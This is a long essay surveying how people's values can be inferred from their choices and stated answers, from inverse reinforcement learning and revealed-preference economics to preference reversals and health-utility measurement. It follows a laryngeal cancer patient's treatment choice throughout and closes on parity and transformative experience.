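r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm tries out a reward function, works out how an agent pursuing it would behave, compares this with the observed behaviour and adjusts the reward until the two match.

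Rawat and Rust believe the largest published application of inferring preferences from behaviour is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent on a measure of overall quality. Estimating these trade-offs helps when a bridge closes, because a program that only copied drivers' usual turns would have little information for choosing another route. Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over time, so past data provide little evidence of what a lower tax would do. One team estimated what Danish drivers wanted from their cars and used the estimates to simulate the effects of tax rates the country had never tried.

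Such predictions are only as good as the inferred reward, and many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that a researcher can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly and adds nothing to it. More generally, one can change any reward r without changing the best behaviour by choosing any function h of the states and setting

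r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. This works like a deposit on a bottle, which the agent receives on entering a state and repays on leaving it, so the total is the same whatever route it takes. But the adjustment uses the old probabilities. When those change, the deposits no longer cancel out, and two rewards that fitted the past equally well can give different predictions.

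At least two explanations fit the patient who chooses radiotherapy at the original odds of 0.6 and 0.4. Her v could be 0.5, or she could get a reward of 1 for having radiotherapy and 0 for having surgery, whatever follows. If surgery improved until it saved 90 per cent of patients, she would switch to it under the first explanation (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, against 0.40) but not under the second.

Beliefs also make values hard to infer, because people act on what they think the probabilities are. Economists often assume that these beliefs match the real probabilities, an assumption they call rational expectations. Sometimes they can instead assume the values and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then used the direction of their serves to infer what they believed about their chances.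 Either way, the researcher has to assume one to infer the other, but a patient's values and her beliefs about her treatment may both be unknown.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the inference is for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts an economic tradition that tries to understand the world with an engineering tradition that tries to act in it. An engineer whose robot scrambles eggs well doesn't need to know whether the inferred reward is the cook's real one, but someone advising a patient about her larynx needs to know whether the inferred values are really hers.

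### Why the same behaviour fits opposite values

Observing someone in more environments can resolve much of this ambiguity if she chooses rationally in all of them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that remains no matter how much we observe her, because it concerns how rational she is.

The argument starts with an observer who knows the person's whole policy π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, and exactly how the world works. Since this observer can already predict everything the person does, watching her for longer would add no information.

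They then divide the source of her behaviour into two parts. One is her reward function R, which represents what she wants. The other is her planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of her reasoning, ignorance and bias. Her behaviour is the result of applying the planner to the reward:

p(R) = π

The observer knows π, the person's behaviour, and wants to find R, the reward function that represents their values. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because the person's planner, the process that turns rewards into behaviour, could ignore the reward and produce π regardless.

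Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that fit any behaviour. In the first, the person is perfectly rational, and her reward is 1 for doing whatever she does and 0 for anything else. In the second, she is perfectly anti-rational, so the reward has the opposite sign and she always picks the action with the lowest reward. In the third, she has no goals, so every reward is zero and her planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. The sign reversal also works for any other explanation. If a planner p and a reward R fit what she does, so do the reward −R and a planner −p that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative.

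Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data, does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate a planner and a reward (Kolmogorov complexity). Given the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour, a few more lines of code can apply its planner to its reward to produce π, and a few more can turn π into any of the three explanations above. Those three are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair. Reversing two signs also takes very little code, so the anti-rational version of her true values is about as simple as the truth.

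How many lines count as "a few" depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages that can express these basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that any sensible account of a person's values and biases is much more complex than the three trivial ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. In support, they point out how much detail a full account would need. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish a person's true values from their exact opposite.

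People nevertheless infer each other's wishes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it, and that we didn't get these from observation alone. For example, nobody seriously thinks that a patient who chooses radiotherapy wants to lose her voice and has picked the wrong treatment. We rule this out by assuming something about people, because the theorem shows that no record of her behaviour could rule it out.

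Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that an assistant that made no such assumptions could not rule out serving the person badly. Whatever it did, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

### Three patients who choose radiotherapy

The anti-rational patient is useful in a proof, but more ordinary explanations of a choice are just as hard to tell apart. All three patients below face the same true odds and choose radiotherapy.

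| Patient | v | Chance of survival she believes surgery offers | How she chooses | Better treatment for her at the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.5 | 0.60 | Compares expected utilities | Radiotherapy (0.40 against 0.30) |
| Mistaken | 0.8 | 0.45 | Compares expected utilities | Surgery (0.48 against 0.40) |
| Panicked | 0.8 | 0.60 | Refuses the operation out of fear | Surgery (0.48 against 0.40) |

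The mistaken patient thinks surgery gives her 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, which is less than the 0.40 she expects from radiotherapy. The panicked patient knows the odds and would choose surgery if she thought it over calmly.

A program built on the assumption that everyone is informed and rational would estimate that v is below two thirds for all three patients, and would be wrong about two of them. If it then advised each patient according to its estimate, it would confirm the mistaken patient's choice and lower her expected utility by 0.08. A program built on the opposite assumption, that patients who refuse surgery are usually frightened or misinformed, would push the informed patient towards an operation that lowers her expected utility by 0.10. The choices alone are not enough to detect either error.

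A doctor would probably be better at inferring a patient's values, because the doctor could ask what the patient thinks the chances are and notice whether the patient is panicking. But the doctor would then be using evidence other than the choice, and a view about which states of mind produce choices that should count as evidence of the patient's values.

### Judging what is good for people who make mistakes

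Economists face the same problem when they want to know whether a tax or a price rise makes people worse off. If people choose imperfectly, their choices don't directly show what is good for them. In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a cautious rule that requires no theory of how people make mistakes. According to the summary in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025), the rule lets us rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

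For the woman who chose drinks in a circle, the rule ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice. It does not rank tea against juice, because she chose juice when only those two were on offer but tea when all three were. The rule leaves gaps like this because it makes few assumptions.

The answers it does give can also be wrong. Akgün and Gerasimou showed that the same pattern of four choices has many possible explanations if people don't always notice every option. She may like tea best but overlook it when the only other drink is juice. Or she may like coffee best and tea least, but notice only tea whenever both are available. The drink she picks from the full menu could therefore be her favourite or her least favourite. The two researchers found 11 such explanations under one theory of attention, 6 under another and 12 under a theory in which people first draw up a shortlist.

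Among real participants whose choices were inconsistent, the theories of attention explained more people than the shortlist theory did. But they would also have fitted more sets of random choices. Akgün and Gerasimou write that "perfect fit may come at the cost of poor identification", since the theories of attention often left thousands of possible explanations for one person's choices.

Some economists instead look for conditions in which people choose well, and use those choices to judge their other choices. Patel describes an experiment by Chetty and colleagues in which shoppers bought significantly less when the price on the label included sales tax than when the tax was added only at the till. The researchers assumed that shoppers who saw the full price were choosing in line with their preferences. This assumption is plausible but normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

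Patel's own work shows how much can depend on such assumptions. Suppose that ten people buy a product at £4, five buy it at £6 and nobody buys it at £10. On the usual interpretation, everyone pays attention and tastes differ, so the five who stopped buying at £6 valued the product at between £4 and £6. If they valued it at £5, the price rise cost them £1 each. But sales would be the same if all ten valued it at £10 and five of them never looked at anything that cost more than £5. Then the rise cost those five £6 each, because they used to pay £4 for something worth £10 to them. Patel proves that a model in which buyers share the same tastes but don't always pay attention can reproduce any pattern of choices generated by a common class of models in which rational buyers have different tastes. Patel also proves that the usual interpretation understates the losses from a price rise if attention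 is the real cause.

He also shows how to recover those losses from sales data alone. If some people are fully attentive at every price, the lowest price at which nobody buys is the value that everyone shares. This method assumes that all buyers have the same preference, which may be tolerable for a household product. It does not work for patients, because we want to find the different values they place on life without a voice.

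### Engagement and stated value

Recommender systems on streaming services and social media infer users' tastes largely from engagement, such as clicks and viewing time. Suppose a woman watches short videos until one in the morning and says the next day that she wishes she had stopped at eleven. She may enjoy the videos more than she admits, or she may value her sleep more but find it hard to stop when the next video starts automatically. Her viewing history is the same either way, and a system trained to maximise viewing time will act as if the first explanation were true.

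Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from advertising, in which a system shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. Counting the purchases more carefully wouldn't correct this error, because the system would need to distinguish adverts that informed buyers from adverts that exploited a weakness. That requires a view of what the buyers wanted in the first place.

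What she says the next morning is useful evidence, but it isn't necessarily more accurate than what she does. People may say they want documentaries because it sounds better than wanting cat videos. Her behaviour at other times could help. If she sets a time limit in the afternoon, when no video is playing, that choice arguably reflects her values better than the one she makes at midnight. The approach Chetty and colleagues took to sales tax would allow a researcher to give the afternoon choice more weight, as long as the researcher explains why it deserves it.

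### What stronger assumptions and richer data can recover

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies when values are inferred from behaviour using only a preference for simplicity. Researchers have therefore tried adding assumptions or data, and several of these additions make it possible to infer something about a person's values.

The most direct approach is to assume that people make a particular kind of error. The logit model recovers differences in utility if people's errors are random, but if the errors are biased in the same direction, it treats the bias as a value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, who infer specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, together with the person's preferences. The researcher has to know in advance which biases to look for.

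Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, assumed that people compare two short pieces of behaviour by regret, which measures how far each falls short of the best possible decisions. Most researchers had assumed that people favour the piece that collects more reward. Under that assumption, people would favour a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit over one that escapes a crash with a scrape, because the first has lost nothing so far, but most people would presumably favour the second.

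Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model are enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. The usual model lacks this guarantee in several situations, including when people's answers contain no randomness. The regret model also predicted real people's comparisons better in a simple simulated world. However, it assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely where people have little expertise. A patient comparing cancer treatments for the first time has little expertise in that choice.

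Asking people to choose from more than two options can also help. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that comparisons between two options can't reveal whether people who like one option also tend to like another, however many comparisons one collects. Suppose there are three treatments, surgery at hospital A, surgery at hospital B and radiotherapy, and patients split evenly between any two of them. Two different populations could produce these splits. In one, anyone who likes surgery at A also likes it at B, and about half of the patients would choose radiotherapy if offered all three treatments. In the other, the three tastes are unrelated, and only a third would choose it.

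Asking people to pick the best of three options distinguishes the two populations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that such answers are enough to recover the whole pattern of average utilities and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero and scale, if utilities follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution and people always choose the option with the highest utility. Their method shows more about how values vary, but because it assumes people always choose what they value most, it can't detect a patient who chooses against her own values.

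Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify its rewards up to a constant. For the patient, this means asking what she would choose at other odds. If radiotherapy saves 40 per cent of patients, and she would choose it over surgery that saves 60 per cent but not over surgery that saves 70 per cent, then her v lies between 0.57 and 0.67. More questions would narrow the range.

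But this works only if the patient believes the survival figures she is given. A woman whose v is 0.8 might privately cut every surgical survival figure by a quarter, perhaps because she thinks surgeons exaggerate. Surgery is then worth to her 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6, times the quoted figure. She will make the same choices at any odds as a woman who believes the figures and has a v of 0.6. To tell the two apart, someone would have to ask what they believe. Another limitation is that a patient faces only one real decision, so her answers about other odds are hypothetical.

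However, an observer may not need to identify a person's values fully to predict their choices. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new circumstances hold for every reward function that fits the data. For instance, both women would switch to surgery if the quoted figure rose to 70 per cent, so a program could predict this without knowing which woman was choosing. It still couldn't determine which treatment was better for each of them at 60 per cent, because their interests differ there even though they make the same choice.

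Sometimes a person is still discovering what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before finding that she enjoys thrillers most. A system that treated her early choices as considered preferences would misjudge her. The paper also analyzes mathematically what an observer could infer from two kinds of learner.

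One kind of learner makes better choices over time, until the average loss from her mistakes shrinks towards zero. An observer of her behaviour can eventually learn which option is best for her simply by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that option is. Someone who settles on thrillers may like them slightly or vastly more than comedies, and will end up watching thrillers in either case.

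The other kind of learner keeps choosing with some randomness, as in the logit model, while her estimates of her own rewards become accurate. Because she still sometimes chooses a comedy, the frequencies of her choices reveal the size of the gap. To reach this result, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to assume that her choices follow the logit formula, that the observer knows how random they are, and that her estimates improve quickly enough. Both results also require many choices, with feedback after each one, but a patient decides about her larynx once and has had no earlier operations from which to learn how she would value life afterwards.

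## Do people have settled preferences that questions can uncover?

If a patient's choice of radiotherapy leaves her v uncertain, a doctor or a computer program could ask how bad life without a voice would be for her, and keep asking until her answers were consistent. This works if she already has a settled value for the questions to uncover. Psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people always have one, because the same person can give conflicting answers to two questions about the same thing.

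### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic had people choose between two bets and later name a price for each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest win, and the other a lower chance of a bigger win. After one experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview in which a student discussed the following pair.

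| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) | 150 points (25 in 36) | 385 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| B | 400 points (35 chances in 36) | 100 points (1 in 36) | 386 points | 400, 400, 400 |

The student chose B over A all three times, yet he always bid more for A. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes. But someone who acted on these answers could pay 550 points for A, swap it for B because he prefers B, and then sell B for 400. He would end up with neither bet and 150 fewer points.

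Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. A choice between two bets has no such natural starting point, so the size of the prize has less influence. In their view, this behaviour needn't be called irrational, but it casts doubt on expected utility theory as a description of how people decide. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that the reversals also occurred outside the laboratory, among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

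An observer who saw only the student's bids would conclude that he valued A more, and one who saw only his choices would conclude that he valued B more. More data of the same kind would make each observer more confident without revealing the conflict.

### Constructed or discovered?

Many psychologists conclude that people often construct their preferences while answering or choosing, rather than retrieving them from memory. Different questions bring different considerations to mind, so a person's preferences can change with the question.

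Medical choices show similar effects. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) described surgery and radiation therapy to three groups of people. People found surgery substantially more attractive relative to radiation when the descriptions gave the probability of living rather than the probability of dying. The information was the same, since a 90 per cent chance of living is a 10 per cent chance of dying. A patient with settled preferences who understood the odds would give the same answer to both descriptions.

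The economist Charles Plott defended a different view, the discovered-preference hypothesis. He argued that people have consistent preferences but may need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are. On this view, the student's answers were early mistakes. Plott and David Grether had themselves confirmed preference reversals in 1979, in experiments meant to explain them away.

The best evidence for Plott's view comes from markets. In 1996, James Cox and Grether reported that people's bids were generally consistent with their choices after five rounds of the same auction. But bidders also see what others will pay, and Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden have suggested that people move their bids towards the prices they observe. If so, the consistency could come from imitation rather than self-knowledge.

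Even if practice makes preferences stable, they may not have existed beforehand. Someone who tries twenty cheeses may end up with a firm favourite that no question could have uncovered at the start. A patient choosing whether to have her larynx removed can't practise, so Plott's hypothesis gives little reason to expect her first answers to be settled, even if it is right about shoppers and traders.

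### Two ways of measuring v

Health economists mostly measure values like v with two methods. One is the standard gamble, which works like the earlier holiday lottery, with full health and death as the two possible results. If a person is indifferent between living in a given state of health for sure and taking a gamble with a 0.8 chance of full health, that state has a utility of 0.8.

In the time trade-off, the person chooses between a longer life in the worse state and a shorter one in full health. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes someone who finds ten years with frequent headaches as good as seven years without them, which puts life with headaches at 0.7. For our patient, full health would mean life with her voice. If she found 20 years without it as good as 14 years with it, v would be 14/20, or 0.7.

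The two methods should give the same number, but the standard gamble usually gives a higher one. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) asked students to imagine falling ill at 50, with 20 years left to live, and used both methods to value three states of health. They then tried to correct the answers for three features of prospect theory: giving extra weight to losses, misjudging probabilities and valuing some years of life more than others. They measured these features separately in each student.

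| State of health | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Corrected gamble | Corrected trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.506 | 0.492 |
| Middle | 0.706 | 0.605 | 0.456 | 0.442 |
| Worst | 0.518 | 0.390 | 0.319 | 0.279 |

The median student weighted a loss twice as heavily as a gain of the same size. Suppose that our patient does the same, that her v is really 0.6, and that she treats life without her voice as her starting point. The standard gamble then offers her a gain of 0.4 if she wins and a loss of 0.6 if she dies, which she weights as 1.2. She will be undecided only when the chance of winning is 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.4 equals 0.25 × 1.2. A doctor using this method would therefore estimate her v at 0.75. That is above the threshold of two thirds in the original example, so the doctor would recommend surgery, even though her real v of 0.6 favours radiotherapy.

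Giving extra weight to losses raises scores in the time trade-off too, so it doesn't explain why the two methods disagree. A more likely reason is that each method also measures something besides health. People tend to treat a large probability as smaller than it is, so they demand better odds in the standard gamble. In the time trade-off, someone who cares little about the distant future will readily give up her last years, so her score will be low even if she would hardly miss her voice.

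After the corrections, the differences between the methods were no longer statistically significant. But the corrected scores may still be wrong. The mildest state has an official Dutch value of 0.876, far above its corrected scores of about 0.5. Lipman and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their sample of young, healthy students. Of the 97 students in the analysis, 29 gave a better state a lower value than a worse one, though leaving them out did not change the main results.

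Whether to correct for a person's fear of losses depends on the task. Both of our patient's treatments carry a risk of death, so a program that predicts her choice must account for how she feels about risk. A program meant to identify v alone would have to separate it from those feelings. Lipman and colleagues avoid calling these departures from expected utility irrational, and a patient might insist that her dread of a gamble is part of what she cares about.

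Some people won't give up any years of life for better health, including most of the patients in *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*. Taken literally, the time trade-off assigns them a utility of 1, as if losing the larynx hadn't made their health any worse. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* suggests another explanation, that people may consider years of life too valuable to trade for a small improvement in health, even hypothetically. Researchers also have to decide how many years to ask about. Ten is the most common number, according to *The time horizon matters*, but a patient of 40 and a patient of 80 may see ten years very differently.

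### Asking the same question again

Another way to test whether a preference is settled is to repeat the question unchanged. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

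In one of these pairs, the first patient would gain 25 years of life from the transplant and had two elderly dependants, while the second would gain 20 years and had one. But the second patient had waited seven years instead of five, and could work 30 hours a week afterwards instead of 10. About 63 per cent of answers favoured the first patient.

In the larger of the two experiments, the 52 participants departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time on the three controversial pairs and at most 1 per cent of the time on the three easy pairs. Only five participants gave the same answer every time on each of the six pairs.

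Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Participants had to confirm each answer and could go back, but they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual ones. They were least consistent when the two patients were about equally deserving, according to the weights the researchers had inferred from the participant's other answers.

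Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session and checked how often two models chose the same patient. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 79.6 per cent of possible pairs of patients. Models of different people agreed on 73.4 per cent, only about six percentage points less. Some of the disagreement came from fitting models to so few answers, since even models fitted to a perfectly consistent decision rule's answers agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time.

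*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, had similar results. It analysed answers from 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Again, they changed more often on pairs that were difficult for them.

Some participants seemed to base their later answers on fewer features of the patients, which could mean they had worked out what mattered to them or were getting tired. Others seemed to keep changing the weight they gave to each feature. Keswani and colleagues say that an AI system should follow a person's considered change of mind but ignore the effects of tiredness, and that it often can't tell which is which from the choices alone. Asking people for their reasons might help, though people don't always know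 why they chose as they did.

These kidney questions were all hypothetical, and the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Patients may answer more consistently about their own lives, or less consistently if they are frightened. Some researchers now use dilemmas to find out what treatment patients would want for themselves.

Nitsch (2022) found low test-retest reliability in measures of how rational a person's choices are, and replicated this in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants in total. Someone who looks consistent in one session may therefore not look consistent in the next, which makes it harder to identify the inconsistent people and treat only their answers with caution.

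### How accurate could a predictor be?

These rates limit how accurate a predictor can be. If a person departs at random from her usual answer to a difficult question 14 per cent of the time, even a program that has her usual answer on record will be right only 86 per cent of the time. A program that asked her once and predicted the same answer again would be right about 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Asking three times and predicting her majority answer would raise its accuracy to about 82 per cent.

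The limit on accuracy differs from question to question. On the easy kidney pairs, a predictor could be right roughly 99 per cent of the time, so its overall score depends heavily on how many easy questions the test includes. A system that scored 95 per cent on a mixture might still do badly on the difficult choices, where people most want advice. If a person's changes of mind follow a pattern, for example because she answers differently when tired, a program given that information could exceed the 86 per cent.

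Keswani and colleagues found that inconsistency made people harder to predict. For each participant, they trained a small neural network on some of the answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for less consistent participants than for more consistent ones. Errors for the less consistent group also tended to increase as more questions passed after training. A language model trained on everyone's answers did worse than the individual networks, but it was a version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

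Difficult questions also reveal the most about a person's values. To measure v precisely, a doctor has to ask about odds at which our patient finds the treatments almost equally good. If surgery saved nobody or everybody, she would answer firmly, but her answer would reveal very little. Boerstler and colleagues point out that for their kidney pairs, too, the most informative answers are the least stable.

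### Options on a par

A choice may be close because the person has no preference between the options, and not only because their answers vary. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two comparable options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If she is right, a patient could know everything relevant about two treatments and about their own values, and still have no preference for a question to uncover.

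Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out her main argument with a choice of dessert. Suppose that you have tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and all that matters is how good they taste to you. The argument goes as follows:

1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse to you than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream tastes better to you than the pie alone.
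3. The pie with whipped cream does not taste better to you than the sorbet.
4. If the pie and the sorbet tasted equally good, the pie with cream would have to taste better than the sorbet. It doesn't, so they are not equally good.

The pie is therefore neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good. The same test applies to our patient. If surgery and radiotherapy were equally good for her, raising the chance of survival after surgery from 60 to 61 per cent should make her prefer surgery. If she still could not decide, the two treatments would not be equally good for her.

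Critics can reply that one option is really better and the person can't tell which. Chang chose desserts to answer this objection, since someone who has just tasted both seems to be the authority on which tastes better to her. Others say that such options can't be compared at all. Chang responds that people often make reasoned choices between them, which would make no sense if they were incomparable. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that most philosophers in the field accept that some choices are hard even with full information, but a minority still blame ignorance.

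The third step of the argument is hard to test experimentally. Under the logit model, with σ at 1, an improvement worth 0.1 would shift an even split only to about 52.5 per cent in favour of the improved option. Someone whose options were equal but who chose with that much randomness would therefore also seem unmoved by the whipped cream, and a researcher would need thousands of choices to distinguish them from someone whose options were on a par. A larger improvement would be easier to detect, but it would also settle many choices between options on a par.

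### Why a commitment looks like an old preference

Chang believes that when a person's reasons favour neither option, she can create a new reason by committing to one of them. If the treatments are on a par for our patient and she decides to be someone who goes on teaching in her own voice, that decision gives her a new reason to choose radiotherapy.

Another patient's v was always 0.5. Both women choose radiotherapy and talk about their voices when friends ask why. If surgery improved slightly, both would still turn it down. A program fitted to their behaviour would infer that both had the same preference before they decided. This would be wrong about the second woman, who had no such preference until she committed herself.

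Asking them afterwards may not help. The woman who committed herself may sincerely remember leaning towards radiotherapy all along, and in experiments on choice blindness, people have sometimes defended choices they never made. The best evidence would be her answers from before the decision, if someone had asked her about several odds and found that she was torn over a wide range of them. Even then, she might only have been unsure of a preference she already had.

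### Does parity limit AI?

Goodman argues that machine-learning systems cannot represent parity, where neither option is better but the two are not equal. Such a system needs an objective function, which reduces everything that matters in a problem to a single number for the system to raise or lower, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If Goodman is right, inferring someone's reward function and having a machine pursue it will fail for hard choices. Goodman concludes that AI "cannot, and should not, resolve" some choices.

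The argument works against any system that gives each option exactly one number and treats those numbers as the person's values. It is a weaker objection to predicting choices. A program could still learn that patients like her split evenly between the two treatments, and it might predict her commitment from her character. A woman who has given up two promotions to stay in the classroom is perhaps more likely to commit herself to keeping her voice. But even if the program predicted her choice correctly, it would be wrong to tell her that she already prefers that option.

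Wang criticises Goodman and Chang for not specifying which kind of AI they mean, not explaining what goes wrong when a machine misses a hard choice, and not offering a constructive proposal. Wang considers the two usual ways for a machine to pursue several goals at once. One is to weight each goal and add up the results, which always produces a verdict, however hard the choice. The other is to list every option that can't be improved on one goal without losing on another. But if the goals were preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and each option achieved only one of them, the list would include both options, even though nobody would hesitate between them.

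Wang explores using a group of models, called an ensemble, to recognise hard choices. To illustrate a simple version with our patient's invented odds, suppose that each model gives her a different v between 0.6 and 0.75. With a 60 per cent chance of survival, surgery scores between 0.36 and 0.45, against 0.40 for radiotherapy. Some models rank surgery higher and others radiotherapy, so the program reports that the choice is hard. If the chance rises to 62 per cent, surgery scores between about 0.37 and 0.47, and the rankings still differ. At 70 per cent, surgery scores at least 0.42, so every model ranks it higher. This reproduces Chang's pattern, in which a small improvement doesn't settle the choice but a large one does.

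However, the models would also disagree if the patient had a precise v that the program hadn't learned. More questions should narrow the range in that case, but not if her values are imprecise. A program that can't distinguish the two cases might keep questioning a patient who has nothing more to reveal, or stop questioning one who does.

Recognising a hard choice would not enable a machine to resolve it. Wang thinks that resolving one, rather than picking at random, would require the machine to revise its own objectives. He also thinks it is unclear whether we should want machines with that much autonomy. This seems less of a problem for a decision aid, because if the program shows that the choice is close, the patient can make the commitment herself.

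Language models can easily write that a choice is difficult, but they may do so less often than people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models, unlike people, rarely expressed indecision about who should receive a kidney. Extra training on a few examples often helped correct this.

### Asking in conversation

A language model can base each question on the last answer, which a printed questionnaire can't do. It could ask our patient what she does all day and, if she says she teaches, ask whether she would be happy to teach with an artificial voice. This might reveal what matters to her in fewer questions, but it might also lead her to form a preference she didn't have when the conversation began.

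In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had language models question people about their preferences. A model that had questioned people was often better at predicting their judgments than one given their written instructions or examples they had labelled. Participants also reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. New considerations are useful to someone making a decision, but they suggest that the questions did more than uncover existing preferences.

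*When and How to Ask* (2026) compares questions about features, such as whether someone wants a comedy, with questions about particular items, such as whether they would like a certain film. In its preliminary user study, participants favoured different types of question at different stages of the conversation. This is some evidence against using a fixed list of questions, but people may favour questions that don't produce more accurate answers.

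Neither study compares conversation with a well-designed questionnaire, so neither shows that conversation measures a person's values better. Researchers could adapt the design of *PRISM-X* (2026) to test this. That study re-recruited 530 people who had rated language models in an earlier study and had each talk to four models, including one fine-tuned on that person's ratings. A similar experiment could build one profile of each person from a conversation and another from a questionnaire of the same length, then check which better predicted the person's choices some weeks later. It would also need to repeat some questions, because a conversation might make people's answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

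The way a model records answers also matters. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a simple comparison system in which a language model asks people how they like information presented. The model then writes a profile that scores each preference from 1 to 5 and leaves out anything the person has no strong preference about. Leaving these out is reasonable when deciding how much detail to put in an answer. But in a medical decision, "I don't have a strong preference" could mean that the patient doesn't care, that she hasn't thought about it, or that she cares deeply about both options and finds them on a par. A profile that left out her answer would hide the difference from her doctor.

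Language models can show the same inconsistency as Lichtenstein and Slovic's student. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models reversed their preferences between choosing and pricing, and warns against relying on the highest reasoning settings alone to prevent this. It recommends testing the formats together whenever a system uses a model both to recommend options and to score them. Otherwise, a decision aid could recommend radiotherapy to a patient but score surgery higher, even if her own answers had been consistent.

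## Can anyone know in advance the value of an experience that will change them?

When a doctor asks our patient how bad life without her voice would be, she has to judge a life she has never lived. She may give the same answer every time and still be wrong about how that life would feel. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that careful thought can't always fix this, because a person can learn how good or bad some experiences are for her only by living through them. If Paul is right, the patient can tell a questionnaire or a chatbot what she expects of life after surgery, but not how much she would later value that life, because she doesn't know.

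### Learning something new and becoming someone new

An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what it is like, and she could not have learned this any other way. Paul illustrates this with Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When she first sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like. Until then, she can't tell whether red will be her favourite colour, or whether seeing it will delight or frighten her.

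An experience is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing their core preferences with very different ones. Tasting durian, a pungent tropical fruit, teaches people something new but rarely changes what they want from life. Villiger's overview *Transformative Experience* (2024) describes Carel and Kidd's proposal that many small experiences can together transform someone, even if none would alone.

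Paul's main example is having a first child, which usually transforms people in both ways. A new mother learns what it is like to hold and look after her own baby, and she may also stop caring about things that used to matter to her. Losing her larynx could also transform our patient in both ways.

### Paul's argument

Applied to any choice of this kind, the argument runs as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough value and a rough probability for each outcome.
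2. In many important personal choices, the value of an outcome depends largely on its subjective value, including what it is like for her to live it.
3. If an outcome involves an epistemically transformative experience, she can't know in advance what it will be like.
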